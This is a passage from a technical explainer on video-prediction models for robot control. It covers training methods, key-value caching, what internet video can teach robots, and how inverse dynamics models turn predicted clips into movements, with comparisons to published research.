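Here xᵢ is a clean frame, εᵢ is random noise, and tᵢ is a noise level between 0 and 1. The first line mixes the clean frame and the noise into the noised frame yᵢ. The model's output, v, estimates the difference between the noise and the clean frame. If the estimate is accurate, xᵢ = yᵢ − tᵢv recovers the clean frame. The weight λ sets how much each noise level counts, Σᵢ adds up the errors at every position, and the average is over many clips and random draws of noise.

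Replacing the clean history x₁…xᵢ₋₁ with the noisy history y₁…yᵢ₋₁ in the same formula gives Diffusion Forcing. Restricting the sum to the last four frames scores only those frames. The table compares the three methods for a 200-frame clip. It assumes that Context Amortization uses the arrangement Ou and colleagues describe, in which the model processes a clean copy and a noised copy side by side.

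| Method | History during training | Frames processed per pass | Frames scored per pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring the last four frames | Clean | 200 | 4 |
| Diffusion Forcing | Noisy | 200 | 200 |
| Context Amortization | Clean | 400 | 200 |

Context Amortization scores 50 times as many frames per pass as the method in the top row. If processing twice as many frames takes twice as much computing, it scores about 25 times as many frames for the same amount of computing. The real benefit is probably smaller, because 200 predictions from one clip overlap heavily, so the model learns less from them than it would from 200 predictions from different clips.

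In outline, Context Amortization is the method other researchers call teacher forcing. *Causal-rCM* (2026), which presents training recipes for causal video models, describes teacher forcing as stable and easy to run in parallel with a suitable attention mask. The published description of Context Amortization shows no clear difference in principle, although Rhoda may have changed the method to handle histories of hundreds of frames.

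With teacher forcing, the model is never trained to continue from its own mistakes, a weakness that Diffusion Forcing was meant to fix. This matters less for a robot in a closed loop, which keeps receiving real camera frames, than for a generator of long films. It matters more for Rhoda's 30-second predictions than for closed-loop control.

### Reusing the history with key-value caching

Causal models can also save a lot of computation when the robot is running. In attention, the model computes a "key" and a "value" for each part of each frame. The key works like a label, and the value holds the information to pass on. When the model generates a new frame, it compares that frame's "query" with the keys of earlier frames, then combines the earlier frames' values, giving more weight to those whose keys match the query better.

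In a causal model, later frames can't change the keys and values of earlier ones, so the system can compute them once, store them, and reuse them for every later prediction. This is called key-value caching. In a bidirectional model, a new frame changes the representations of all the earlier ones, so the stored values would be out of date.

Suppose the model has 200 frames of history, works at 20 frames a second, and generates a half-second clip of ten frames in five denoising steps. Without a cache, it would process all 210 frames at each step, or 1,050 in total. With a cache, it processes the ten new frames at each step and the four camera frames that arrived during a 200-millisecond cycle just once, for a total of 54, about a nineteenth as many.

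The model still has to compare each new frame with everything in the cache, so computing time and memory grow as the history gets longer. Developers can cap both by keeping only the most recent frames, but the model then loses access to anything older, which matters for tasks that depend on what happened earlier.

### LingBot-VA 2.0, the closest published comparison

Zhang and colleagues also argue that video generators made for digital content suit robots poorly because they compress video in a way that preserves appearance better than physical structure, run too slowly for control, and don't learn from web video how actions change a scene. The team therefore built both the compression system and the causal video model in LingBot-VA 2.0 for robots from the start.

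The compression system learns to reconstruct video, as usual, and also to match the features of an existing image-recognition model, so that its compressed frames carry more information about what is in the scene. It also learns a compact code for the change between successive frames. This code serves as a kind of action label for videos that have none.

The video model has about 13 billion parameters, of which about 1.9 billion are active at a time. Zhang and colleagues train it with clean history half the time and add a small amount of noise to the history the other half, to prepare the model for its own errors. They also vary the length of the history at random, from one block of frames to 64, so the same model can run with short or long histories. The longest history they tested covers roughly 500 camera frames, comparable to the "hundreds of frames" that Rhoda reports for the DVA.

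Successive frames often look almost the same, so a model can score well by copying the last frame with small changes, without learning much about how things move. Context Amortization could have this problem too. To address it, Zhang and colleagues also added small modules that predict up to three blocks further ahead during training. In a test on RoboTwin, a set of simulated tasks for two-armed robots, the model with these modules did as well after 20,000 training steps as the model without them did after 45,000. The advantage was greatest at 50 frames a second, where neighbouring frames are most alike. Rhoda has not said whether it does anything similar.

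The new compression system also helped. Zhang and colleagues trained two smaller models from scratch on the same amount of data, one with their system and one with Wan2.2's. With their system, average success across 50 RoboTwin tasks was 86.6% on the easy version, compared with 78.0% for Wan2.2's, and 83.1% on the hard version, compared with 76.0%. Rhoda's post doesn't include a comparable test of its video compression.

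To make the full model fast enough for control, Rhoda AI reduced the number of denoising steps, used lower-precision arithmetic, managed the key-value cache more efficiently and removed other overheads. Together, these changes cut the time per prediction from 927 to 142 milliseconds, so the robot gets about seven new predictions a second. Each prediction supplies 32 commands, so the paper reports the speed as 225 commands a second.

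The evidence for training causally from scratch is weaker. LingBot-VA 2.0 averaged 93.6% on RoboTwin, while the first version, which was converted from a bidirectional model, averaged 92.2%. The new version also did better overall on four real-world tasks, such as putting pens in a cup, after 20 demonstrations of each. Zhang and colleagues credit the causal pretraining for the real-world gains, but they also changed the compression system, the architecture and the training data. Neither they nor Rhoda have published a direct test, which would train two otherwise identical models on the same videos, one causal from the start and one converted partway through, and then train both on the same robot data.

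## What internet video can and cannot teach a robot

Rhoda's rough count of its pretraining videos, hundreds of millions, is consistent with the hundreds of years of footage that RoboPapers reports. If 300 million videos last 300 years in total, the average length is:

300 × 31.6 million seconds ÷ 300 million ≈ 32 seconds

Rhoda AI argues that video exists at a scale orders of magnitude larger than robot datasets. That is surely true of the web as a whole, but the video Rhoda trained on may total only about three hundred years, or 2.6 million hours. This would be about four times the 700,000 hours of robot data that Wooten said one group had announced. If so, the advantage lies more in variety than in quantity. *Towards Generalist Robot Learning from Internet Video* (2024), a survey of earlier research, had described internet video as far larger and more diverse than the largest open robot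 dataset.

Rhoda's collection includes footage with no obvious connection to handling objects, such as waves on a beach. Singh's theory, given in an interview summarised in TBPN Digest's *Rhoda AI emerges from stealth with $450M Series A* (2026), is that the model learns general physics from all of it, much as ChatGPT learned from far more than Shakespeare. A direct test would compare a model trained on everything with one trained only on clips of hands and tools at work, but Rhoda has not published such a comparison. Topic Queue's *A Million Hours of Human Video, Zero Robot Frames* describes two labs' reports of gains from scaling up human video. Those reports support training on video of people, but they are little evidence that footage of waves helps, and neither lab has released its model.

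Rhoda has not disclosed where its videos came from, what rights it has to use them or how it filtered them. Filtering affects what the model learns, because the web is full of cartoons, special effects and abrupt cuts, and a model that learns to predict such clips well also learns that objects sometimes vanish. NVIDIA gives a little more detail about the training data for Cosmos 3, its open model for robots and other machines. NVIDIA's *Beyond VLAs* lists 767 million images, 348 million videos of real-world dynamics and 8 million action samples.

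### What a model can learn by predicting video

Suppose a training clip shows a cup sliding off a table. A model that predicts a hovering cup makes a larger error than one that predicts a falling cup, so training pushes the model towards predicting the fall. Nobody has to label the clip, because the next frames show what happened. The same process can teach the model how a towel creases when someone lifts one corner. If the cup passes behind a cereal box, the model has to keep track of it while it is hidden to predict where it will reappear.

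NVIDIA uses similar examples to explain what image-and-text training leaves out, including where a released object lands and what happens to a mug when a gripper closes. Wooten compared the result of video training to a child's intuition, and told Koetsier that children can catch an apple long before they learn the law of gravity.

Videos of people also show how they usually act, such as taking a hot mug by its handle or steadying a jar while twisting off the lid. A model that predicts such clips learns which actions are likely and what those actions do, and a policy needs both. Robot experiments in *Video Generators are Robot Policies* (2025) offer some support for this. Video without action labels gave important benefits on tasks new to the robot, and the robot's success depended closely on the video the model generated.

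### What the camera doesn't record

A video of someone lifting a cup doesn't show how hard they squeeze. For a gripper with two fingers, the cup stays in place if:

2μN ≥ mg

Here N is the force from each finger, μ is the coefficient of friction, m is the cup's mass and g is 9.8 metres per second squared. If μ is 0.5, an empty cup weighing 200 grams needs about 2 newtons from each finger, and adding 400 grams of coffee raises that to about 6. If the cup is rigid and opaque, the two grips look the same until the cup slips.

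Closed-loop control lets the robot try again after a slip. But once the fingers are touching the cup, a tighter grip looks almost identical to a loose one, so the inverse dynamics model has very little visible change to translate into force. Other sensors can help, but Rhoda AI doesn't mention touch among the video model's inputs. Motor load could partly replace touch sensing, though Rhoda has not said whether its models use it.

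Web videos also contain little or no footage of the robot the model will control. They show plenty of five-fingered hands, whereas the robot may have a two-fingered gripper and cameras at unusual angles. Post-training on the robot's own recordings has to fill this gap. Rhoda is also trying to make its hardware easier to predict. Singh told TBPN that the company wants a robot with linear kinematics that an AI model can simulate accurately, because elastic or compliant mechanisms are harder to model.

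### How well video generators follow physical laws

Wooten described the physics in videos from OpenAI's Sora as plausible but "not perfect". *How Far Is Video Generation from World Model?* (2024), by Kang, Yue and colleagues, was an early attempt to find out what such models learn. They trained video models on simulated clips of simple shapes that moved and collided. The models predicted well in situations that resembled their training data and failed outside that range. They appeared to imitate the closest training example instead of applying a general law, matching examples by colour before size, speed or shape. Their training data was narrow and artificial, so the result doesn't carry over directly to a model trained on the web. But if large models work similarly, varied video helps mainly by making more situations familiar.

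Newer tests cover general-purpose generators and many more kinds of physics. *PhyGround* (Lin, Akbari and colleagues, 2026) uses 250 prompts, each with an expected physical outcome, and human ratings of the videos that eight generators produced. It scores 13 laws of solid mechanics, fluids and optics separately, because a single overall score can hide a failure on one law.

Other researchers measure the objects in the video instead of asking for opinions. A ball falling from rest should drop about 5 centimetres in the first tenth of a second, 20 centimetres after two tenths and 44 after three. A generated ball that falls at a constant speed can look smooth from frame to frame and still be wrong. *World Models' Last Exam in Physics* (2026) applied measurements to eight generators on 40 controlled tasks, from mechanics to surface tension. It found a gap between the videos' coherence over time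 and their performance on the physical tests, and results varied widely between tasks. *PVBench* (2026) extends the measurements to 46 aspects of a video, including whether it obeys conservation laws, partly because earlier benchmarks relied on coarse judgements by other AI models.

None of these tests included Rhoda's model, which predicts half a second of video and so has less time to drift than a generator that makes a whole clip from a prompt. Mistakes about melting or reflections would also rarely matter when a robot picks up a cup, but falling objects would be harder to handle. If a model underestimates gravity by 20%, its prediction for a dropped cup is off by 4 centimetres after 0.2 seconds and about 25 centimetres after half a second. The tests therefore give good reason to doubt that realistic-looking video is accurate enough for fast movements, but much less reason for slow ones.

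### Whether video pretraining makes robots more robust

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), who did not develop LingBot-VA 2.0, tested in simulation whether a policy built on a video model copes better with change. Their paper, *Do World Action Models Generalize Better than VLAs?*, compares world action models with VLAs on RoboTwin 2.0-Plus, a benchmark for two-armed robots, and LIBERO-Plus, a benchmark for single-armed ones. Both benchmarks change one of seven things in tasks the policies have trained on: the camera position, the robot's starting pose, the wording of the instruction, the lighting, the background, the amount of image noise, or the layout of objects.

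The table shows success rates in per cent for three of the policies. The first version of LingBot-VA is closest to Rhoda's design. Cosmos-Policy is a world action model built on NVIDIA's Cosmos video model, and π0.5 is a VLA from Physical Intelligence.

| Benchmark and policy | No change | Camera | Starting pose | Lighting | Image noise | Layout | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two arms: LingBot-VA | 92.1 | 28.9 | 36.2 | 89.0 | 80.9 | 87.9 | 74.2 |
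| Two arms: π0.5 | 78.4 | 45.6 | 27.6 | 49.6 | 64.9 | 56.8 | 58.6 |
| One arm: Cosmos-Policy | 98.5 | 75.8 | 63.3 | 96.5 | 92.7 | 82.2 | 82.2 |
| One arm: π0.5 | 96.9 | 75.4 | 77.5 | 96.9 | 89.7 | 85.7 | 85.7 |

Changing the lighting barely affected LingBot-VA's success rate, but moving the camera cut it by more than two thirds. This fits what a video model can learn from the web. From clips of cups in many kitchens, it can learn that shadows don't change what a hand can do, but those clips don't show how a particular robot's movements look from a new angle. Zhang and colleagues conclude that video pretraining offers limited benefit when the geometry of the scene changes.

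The weakness with starting poses isn't inherent to video pretraining, though. MOTUS, a hybrid that trains a video model alongside a vision-language model, succeeded in 85.0% of the two-armed trials with a changed starting pose. But it succeeded in only 21.6% of trials when the camera moved, which was even worse than LingBot-VA.

LingBot-VA's overall lead over π0.5 comes partly from its higher starting success rate. It averaged 71.6% across the seven kinds of change, which is 78% of its score without changes. π0.5 kept 71% of its original score, and X-VLA, another VLA, kept 78%. By this measure, LingBot-VA was no more robust than X-VLA, although it was much better at the tasks without the changes.

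Speed is another complication. For the two-armed tasks, LingBot-VA used 25 denoising steps for video and 50 for actions, so each prediction took 5.2 seconds. On real robots, it uses three steps for video and five for actions, and a prediction takes 480 milliseconds, compared with 63 milliseconds for π0.5. Zhang and colleagues didn't measure its robustness at the faster setting, the relevant one for a system like Rhoda's.

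Zhang and colleagues found that π0.5 had the highest overall score of any policy they compared on the one-armed tasks, which they attribute to its varied training on robot and web data. That partly supports Rhoda, which wants to avoid collecting so much robot data, but it also shows that a developer who already has such data may not need a video model. But *LIBERO-Plus* (2025), the paper that introduced the benchmark, found most VLAs brittle when the camera or starting pose changed. Almost all ignored their language instructions, and some appeared to replay memorised movements without using visual feedback.

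Later results have changed the ranking without settling the question. *ΔWAM* (2026) describes a world action model that reached 87.8% on LIBERO-Plus, 2.1 points above π0.5, without large-scale pretraining on robot data, although changes of viewpoint remained difficult. But in a wider comparison, *OpenWAM* found that world action models did better in conditions like those in their training data, while VLAs did better in unfamiliar ones, and that enough varied data could make up for either weakness. The weakness of world action models in unfamiliar conditions is awkward for Rhoda, because coping with such conditions is the main benefit it expects from web video.

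How a policy uses its video model may matter more than whether it is labelled a "WAM" or a "VLA". *Faster-WAM* (2026) compared two policies built on the same pretrained generator, Wan2.2-5B. They did about equally well on the standard one-armed tasks. Under the LIBERO-Plus changes, the policy with more of its capacity in the video model and less in a separate action module succeeded 78.3% of the time, compared with 51.5% for the other. That favours Rhoda's decision to have the video model determine what should happen, although the DVA's inverse dynamics model works differently from either policy's action module.

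Adding future prediction to a VLA can help too. *What Matters for World Modeling in Vision-Language-Action Models?* (2026) tested four ways of doing this, and all four outperformed a version that learned only actions, both in familiar conditions and on LIBERO-Plus. *Beyond Task Success* (2026) offers a possible reason. In simulation, world action models often disturbed nearby objects less and had internal features that were more related to the future, but this correlation doesn't establish that one caused the other.

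Tests on real robots are scarcer. *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies*, the paper on NVIDIA's DreamZero, reports that the model generalizes to new tasks and surroundings more than twice as well as leading VLAs. Zhang and colleagues left DreamZero out of their comparison because its released version didn't fit the benchmarks and retraining it would have cost too much.

### Learning from people who move differently

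Web video mostly shows people, whose hands and habits differ from a robot's. In *EgoWAM*, Li, Yin and colleagues (2026) tested what a policy should predict to learn from people. Their recordings came from people wearing camera glasses, and their two-armed robot wore the same kind. It had to place a cup on a saucer, fold a T-shirt and load groceries into a bag.

The team collected between 300 and 360 robot demonstrations for each task and added human recordings, up to about ten times as many. Every version of the policy had the same core network and learned actions in the same way. Most also had to predict the future during training, and Li and colleagues changed only the form of that prediction:

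- **Pixels.** The policy predicted a later camera frame, in the compressed form that a video generator uses.
- **DINO features.** DINO is an image-recognition model that describes each patch of an image as a list of numbers. These numbers reflect what is in the patch more than its exact colours.
- **3D flow.** The policy predicted how far each visible point would move in three dimensions, with the camera's own movement subtracted.

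The 3D flow of a point is F = X̃ₜ₊ₜ′ − Xₜ, where Xₜ is its position now and X̃ₜ₊ₜ′ is its position t′ seconds later, as measured from where the camera is now. If someone wearing a camera on their head turns their head while lifting a cup 10 centimetres, every pixel changes, but the flow is close to zero for the table and 10 centimetres upwards for the cup. The flow would be the same if a gripper lifted the cup.

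When the robot simply copied human actions, it often did worse than a version trained without human data, as on the cup and T-shirt tasks. People tended to hold the cup from the side, but the gripper had to take it from the front, so the robot attempted movements it couldn't carry out. Using the same recordings to predict DINO features or 3D flow consistently improved performance. DINO features improved performance with new objects and surroundings by up to four times, and 3D flow improved it in familiar conditions by 20–30%.

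Pixel prediction transferred poorly to the robot, which closed its gripper on empty air in the grocery task and left the last fold of the T-shirt unfinished. Starting from a pretrained video generator didn't fix this. When further trained on robot data alone, that version predicted that the bag would open before the robot had done anything. The team ran 1,800 trials, but only 20 per method for each task in familiar conditions and 20 in unfamiliar ones. A success rate of 50% from 20 trials has a margin of error of about 22 percentage points, so the overall pattern is more reliable than any single score.

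This result may not carry over to the DVA, which also learns from people by predicting video, because all of these policies predicted the future only during training. On the robot, they dropped the prediction and output actions directly, so the experiment measured how well each prediction target shaped a shared network. The DVA instead uses the predicted video as its plan. Rhoda's model also trains first on web video, at a vastly larger scale than the human recordings here, and then on robot recordings. The pretrained generator in EgoWAM had only 1.3 billion parameters.

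The result about camera movement probably does apply to Rhoda. Pixel prediction improved when the human demonstrators copied the robot's viewpoint and kept their heads still. The camera often moves in web videos, so Rhoda's model has to learn to separate the camera's movement from the movement of objects. Its scale may help, but Rhoda hasn't published a test of this.

### Predicting features instead of pixels

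A more general argument against predicting pixels is that most of them don't matter to the robot. A 640-by-480 camera image has 307,200 pixels. If a gripper closes just beside a cup handle instead of around it, perhaps 500 of them change, or less than 0.2% of the image. The pattern on the tablecloth may cover half the image. A model trained to weight every pixel equally therefore gains more from predicting the tablecloth correctly than the grip.

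V-JEPA 2, a video model that Meta published in 2025, avoids this by predicting features. The difference is in the error that training reduces:

Pixel error = ‖x̂ − x‖²

Feature error = ‖ŝ − f(x)‖²

In the first line, x is the real frame and x̂ is the prediction. In the second, an encoder f turns the real frame into a shorter description, and the model predicts that description as ŝ. A good encoder leaves out the unpredictable shimmer of the tablecloth and keeps the position of the gripper. But if an encoder gives every frame the same description, the model can predict it perfectly without learning anything about the video. Developers therefore have to freeze the encoder in advance, as Li and colleagues did with DINO, or train it in a way that prevents this collapse.

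Meta pretrained V-JEPA 2 on more than a million hours of internet video, then trained a version on less than 62 hours of robot recordings to predict the features that would follow from a given action. The robot compares possible actions and picks the one whose predicted features are closest to those of a goal image. It therefore needs a picture of the goal and time to compare the options, but no inverse dynamics model.

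One argument for generating video instead is that it makes direct use of web-scale pretraining, because the model predicts video both in pretraining and on the robot. This argument is weaker against feature prediction, which can also start from web video, as V-JEPA 2 does. 3D flow is harder to learn from web video, because Li and colleagues relied on camera positions recorded by the glasses, and ordinary web clips don't include them. A developer would have to estimate those positions for hundreds of millions of videos. The other argument is that people can see what the robot is about to do by watching a generated video, but they can't interpret a list of features unless another model converts it back into an image.

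Results from robots don't clearly favour either predicting video or predicting features of it. In the comparison by Zhang and colleagues, VLA-JEPA, a VLA that also learns to predict features of human video, scored 77.9% on LIBERO-Plus, slightly below the two world action models that predict video, at 80.3% and 82.2%. *Robust-WAM* (2026) combined the approaches by giving video-generating policies an additional semantic target, which raised one policy from 49.7% to 58.9% on LIBERO-Plus and another from 78.0% to 80.9%. LDA-1B, which predicts semantic features without first having learned to generate video, reached only 45.5%, though it differs from the others in more than its pretraining.

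Developers can also get more from the compressed frames that video generators already use. Training for pixel reconstruction doesn't explicitly teach a model 3D geometry, but according to Topic Queue, work on a model called Flex-π showed that an ordinary generator's compression system can store 3D point maps almost without loss. The model can then learn geometry and DINO features alongside normal images. Rhoda could in principle do this, or build recognition features into the compression itself as LingBot-VA 2.0 does, and still produce a clip people can watch.

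## How predicted video is turned into robot movements

FutureVision's inverse dynamics model takes the clip the video model just generated and outputs the motion of the end effector, the gripper or tool at the end of the arm. Systems of this kind commonly use seven numbers for each step: three for position, three for orientation and one for how far the gripper is open. Ordinary control software then calculates the joint angles. A seven-jointed arm can hold its gripper in one spot with the elbow at many heights, but the control software can choose one without any information about the task.

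### Why inferring a movement is easier than choosing one

A gripper ten centimetres from a cup could reach for the handle or the rim, approach from the side or from above, or wait until somebody's hand is out of the way. A policy that outputs actions directly has to learn this range of reasonable actions. The inverse dynamics model instead might receive a clip in which the gripper moves two centimetres to the left and begins to close, and very few movements fit that clip.

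Much of this work is geometry. For a simple camera, the distance that the gripper moves sideways is:

Δx = Z × Δu ÷ f

Here Z is the gripper's distance from the camera, Δu is its shift in the image in pixels, and f is the camera's focal length, also in pixels. If Z is 0.8 metres, f is 600 and the gripper shifts by 15 pixels, it has moved 2 centimetres. A neural network has to learn something equivalent to this formula, though it doesn't apply it explicitly. The relationship is the same for a cup as for a spanner.

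Movement towards the camera is harder to measure. A gripper 10 centimetres wide spans 75 pixels at a distance of 0.8 metres, and about 77 after moving 2 centimetres closer. An error of one pixel in the clip therefore means an error of just over a millimetre sideways, but about a centimetre in depth if depth is judged from the gripper's width alone. A second camera or a view of the rest of the arm makes depth easier to judge.

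### Ten hours of a robot's own movements

Rhoda says its inverse dynamics model is small and needs about ten hours of data for each type of robot. At 20 frames a second, ten hours gives 720,000 pairs of successive frames, each with a recorded movement. The data only has to show how the robot's body moves, and Rhoda says even random motions will do. It also says the resulting model works for new tasks and on other robots of the same type. The Robot Report also gives a figure of ten hours, but it refers to the teleoperation data for a new task, which has to show someone doing the job well.

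The idea is older than realistic generated video. In *Behavioral Cloning from Observation* (2018), an agent learns an inverse dynamics model from experience of its own body before it receives any demonstrations. It then uses the model to infer the missing actions in demonstrations that show only what happened. *Augmented Behavioral Cloning from Observation* (2020) describes gathering that experience with a random policy, so nobody has to steer the agent. *Adversarial Active Exploration for Inverse Dynamics Model Learning* (2018) supports this for easy cases, reporting that simulated robot arms with relatively simple dynamics didn't need a sophisticated exploration strategy to learn the model.

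Random motion produces plenty of data about moving through free space but little about contact. An arm moving randomly over a table may knock a cup many times without grasping and lifting it. The model then has few examples in which the cup stops the fingers from closing. *Concurrent Training Improves the Performance of Behavioral Cloning from Observation* (2020) addresses this kind of gap by repeatedly adding data from the latest policy, so that the training examples come to resemble the task. It also warns that an inverse dynamics model may sometimes be harder to learn than the policy itself. That seems unlikely for reaching towards a cup, but it could happen in a task that depends mostly on contact, such as pressing a tight lid onto a jar.

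Rhoda's claim about reuse is plausible because the geometry doesn't change with the task. But a second robot of the same type would need its cameras in nearly the same places, or the same movement would look different.

### Separating prediction from translation

In *mimic-video*, Pai, Achenbach and colleagues (2025) tested whether turning predicted video into robot movements really is the easy part. Their system combines Cosmos-Predict2, a two-billion-parameter NVIDIA video model, with a smaller action decoder that serves as the inverse dynamics model. They train the decoder while keeping the video model frozen.

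In what the team calls an "oracle" study, the decoder received either the video model's prediction or real footage of an expert completing the task, which no working robot could have in advance. With predicted video, the success rate depended on the video model and rose when the team fine-tuned that model on robot footage. With expert footage, success was nearly perfect even without the fine-tuning. Most failures therefore came from bad predictions rather than from decoding. This strongly supports Rhoda's division of labour between the video model and the decoder, although the near-perfect result shows only that the decoder works well on correct video.

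Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Video World Models with Executable Robot Actions via Inverse Dynamics Rewards*, ran a similar check on a translator that, like Rhoda's, works from finished frames. Across 21 simulated tasks, a two-armed robot succeeded 89.5% of the time when the translator used real demonstration videos and 45.8% of the time when it used generated video. Imperfect translation therefore accounted for a loss of 10.5 percentage points, and prediction lowered the success rate by another 43.7 points, about four times as much.

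Pai and colleagues also measured how much action data the decoder needs. They compared mimic-video with a VLA that had an identical decoder but a vision-language model in place of the video model. On LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks with 50 demonstrations each, mimic-video matched the VLA's best success rate with 10% of the data, or about five demonstrations per task. With one demonstration per task, it averaged a 77% success rate. The VLA had the same structure as π0.5 but lacked its large-scale pretraining on robot data. This makes the comparison between video and language pretraining fairer, but the result doesn't show that mimic-video would need less data than π0.5 itself.

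A real two-armed robot with humanoid hands sorted packages successfully in 93% of attempts after a decoder learned from about 1.6 hours of recordings. It stowed a measuring tape in a box in 72% of attempts, using about 2.2 hours of recordings. But the team had also fine-tuned the video model on 200 hours of robot video, so the method mainly reduced the data needed for each individual task. The short recordings were teleoperated demonstrations of the tasks, so the experiment doesn't test Rhoda's claim about random motions.

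The method also uses more computing in place of data. In the version that Pai and colleagues presented at the Robotics: Science and Systems conference in 2026, each training update on LIBERO takes 3.8 quadrillion arithmetic operations, about 70 times the VLA's 55 trillion. They argue that this is worthwhile because computing is easier to obtain than expert demonstrations.

### Finished video or unfinished features

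Rhoda's inverse dynamics model receives a finished clip, whereas mimic-video's decoder receives the numbers inside one of the video model's middle layers. The video model computes these numbers from the recent frames and a noisy version of the future. A clearer future does not necessarily produce better movements. In SIMPLER-Bridge, another set of simulated tasks, the best single setting left the future as pure noise, with no denoising.

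Pai and colleagues suggest two reasons. The first is that the decoder learned from real footage, so a finished prediction with small flaws is unfamiliar input, and noise hides those flaws. The second is that the numbers inside the video model become less informative near the end of denoising, when the model has little left to change. Only the first reason applies to Rhoda, because its translator uses the frames rather than the video model's internal numbers. Rhoda could reduce the problem by training the translator on slightly distorted frames.

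The best amount of denoising varied between tasks. When Pai and colleagues chose it separately for each task, average success rose from 46.9% to 56.3%, so a clearer prediction evidently helps with some tasks. Finished frames also let a developer train the translator on ordinary robot recordings and keep it when switching to a new video model, whereas mimic-video's decoder works only with the internal features of one model.

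This difference matters for an objection to small translators. In *Disentangled Robot Learning via Separate Forward and Inverse Dynamics Pretraining*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that developers put great effort into the video model but pair it with a simple, undertrained inverse dynamics model, which becomes the bottleneck. Their system, DeFI, pretrains both models on large collections of human and robot video.

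Most of that video has no action labels, so DeFI's translator learns from pairs of frames about a second apart. It compresses the change between them into a short code, and another network predicts the later frame's features from the earlier frame and the code. If the code leaves out the movement, the prediction fails. Fine-tuning on robot data then connects these codes to robot commands. DeFI succeeded in 81.3% of real-world trials and completed an average of 4.51 of five consecutive instructions on CALVIN, a simulated benchmark.

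The oracle study doesn't fully resolve this objection. The decoder in mimic-video is small, but it reads features from a video model that has already learned a lot about motion. A translator that reads finished frames has to extract the motion itself. Ten hours may well be enough for one robot with fixed cameras, but a translator for many robots and camera positions would probably benefit from pretraining like DeFI's.

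### How translation fails

Generated video often looks convincing while showing the robot doing something impossible, such as bending its arm where it has no joint or jumping from one position to another between frames. The inverse dynamics model has learned only from real robots, and it turns these errors into jitter, sudden joint movements or commands outside the robot's limits. Wang and colleagues call this mismatch the executability gap.

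Even small artifacts can have large effects. Suppose a gripper is standing still, but in one frame it appears 1 centimetre to the left. At 16 frames a second, the acceleration that would take it there and back is:

a = (xₜ₊₁ − 2xₜ + xₜ₋₁) ÷ Δt² = −2 × 0.01 ÷ (1/16)² ≈ −5.1 metres per second squared

An error that a viewer might not notice can produce about half the acceleration of a falling object. A filter could smooth the commands after translation, but a smoother path can still lead to the wrong place. Developers could instead generate several clips and discard the bad ones, but Wang and colleagues consider this inefficient because generating video takes so much computation.

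When a hand closes around a cup, the cup and the back of the hand can hide the fingers from the camera, so many finger positions fit the same image. A limited view can greatly reduce a robot's success rate. In Pai and colleagues' tests on a real robot, a conventional policy used for comparison succeeded in 30% of attempts at the package task with one camera overlooking the workspace, and in 74.1% with wrist cameras as well. Their own system, using only the single camera, outperformed both setups. They credit the video model's ability to predict what the camera can't see, but they also list the single view as a limitation.

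Force is harder to recover, because a firm grip and a loose one can look identical. Friction causes a similar problem when the robot pushes an object. A cup that leaves the gripper at speed v slides a distance of:

d = v² ÷ (2μg)

where μ is the coefficient of friction and g is 9.8 metres per second squared. To slide 20 centimetres, the cup needs a speed of about 0.9 metres per second if μ is 0.2, and about 1.25 if μ is 0.4. The images before and after the slide are the same in both cases. In *Adversarial Active Exploration for Inverse Dynamics Model Learning*, every method failed to learn a successful model for a sliding task, including one that trained on expert demonstrations. The paper attributes this to factors that the model couldn't observe. A full clip makes the problem easier, since the cup's speed is visible in the frames between, but the force needed to reach that speed still depends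 on the cup's weight.

A clip can also show a natural movement that the robot can't make. On the arms that Wang and colleagues used, the fifth joint turns only 75 degrees in either direction. If the clip shows a tilt that needs 90 degrees at that joint, the arm stops 15 degrees short and may spill the coffee. The risk is greater for a video model that has learned mostly from videos of people, although post-training on the robot's own recordings should make such clips rarer.

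### Training the video model to make executable clips

Wang and colleagues' method, Executable Video Alignment (EVA), uses the inverse dynamics model to improve the video model. For each starting image and instruction, the video model generates eight clips, and the inverse dynamics model translates them into movements. EVA then scores each clip by its movements:

Reward = −(0.5 × P_jerk + 0.25 × P_acceleration + 2 × P_speed limit + 1 × P_acceleration limit)

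Jerk is the rate at which acceleration changes. The penalties for jerk and acceleration discourage any rough motion, while the other two penalties apply only when a movement exceeds the robot's limits. Training then makes clips that score above their group's average more likely and clips that score below it less likely.

The table shows the results in per cent. Human raters judged clips for 210 prompts. The simulated success rates come from 1,050 trials, and each real-robot rate comes from 100.

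| Measure | Before EVA | After EVA |
|---|---|---|
| Clips in which the arm keeps its shape and moves continuously | 70.5 | 91.4 |
| Clips with plausible contact | 83.3 | 86.2 |
| Clips that follow the instruction | 90.5 | 89.5 |
| Clips without any of these faults that also complete the task | 68.1 | 83.8 |
| Success on 21 simulated tasks | 45.8 | 52.3 |
| Success on five real tasks from the training data | 52 | 64 |
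| Success on five new real tasks | 42 | 60 |

EVA greatly improved the robot's appearance in the clips but had a smaller effect on success in simulation. If every clip that the raters considered perfect had worked as often as real footage, success would have risen from about 61% to 75%. The actual rates were much lower, so many clips probably contained errors that people couldn't see, such as a gripper a few millimetres out of place.

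The 18-point gain on new real tasks is unlikely to be due to chance, but the 12-point gain on familiar ones could be. For comparison, the VLA π0 succeeded in 51% of trials on the familiar tasks and 11% on the new ones.

The same inverse dynamics model scored the clips and controlled the robot, so EVA might have learned only to suit that model's quirks. Wang and colleagues therefore translated the clips into robot movements with a second model that had not been used in training. The success rate in simulation rose by 6.2 percentage points, compared with 6.5 with the original model, which suggests that the video itself had improved.

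The reward is higher for smoother movement, so an arm that barely moves can score well. With prolonged training, the video model began to produce nearly motionless clips, as well as clips with unrealistic robot shapes and incorrect contacts that still scored well. Wang and colleagues limited how far the model could drift from its original version and stopped training before such clips became persistent. The reward also doesn't measure friction or contact forces, so a smooth movement that crushes the cup can score as well as a gentle one.

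EVA's robot executes 49 frames, or about three seconds of movement, before generating a new clip. FutureVision predicts only about half a second at a time, so its robot should follow a bad clip for less time. But a single bad frame can still cause a sudden movement.

### Telling a bad decision from a bad translation

When a robot fails to grasp a cup, its developers can compare the predicted clip with what the arm did. If the clip shows the gripper closing beside the cup and the arm does the same, the error came from the video model, which probably needs better examples of the task. If the clip shows a good grip but the gripper ends up two centimetres away, the inverse dynamics model is the more likely source of the error, and more recordings of the robot moving may help. Developers should also check whether the cup moved after the last camera frame and whether the arm carried out its commands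 accurately.

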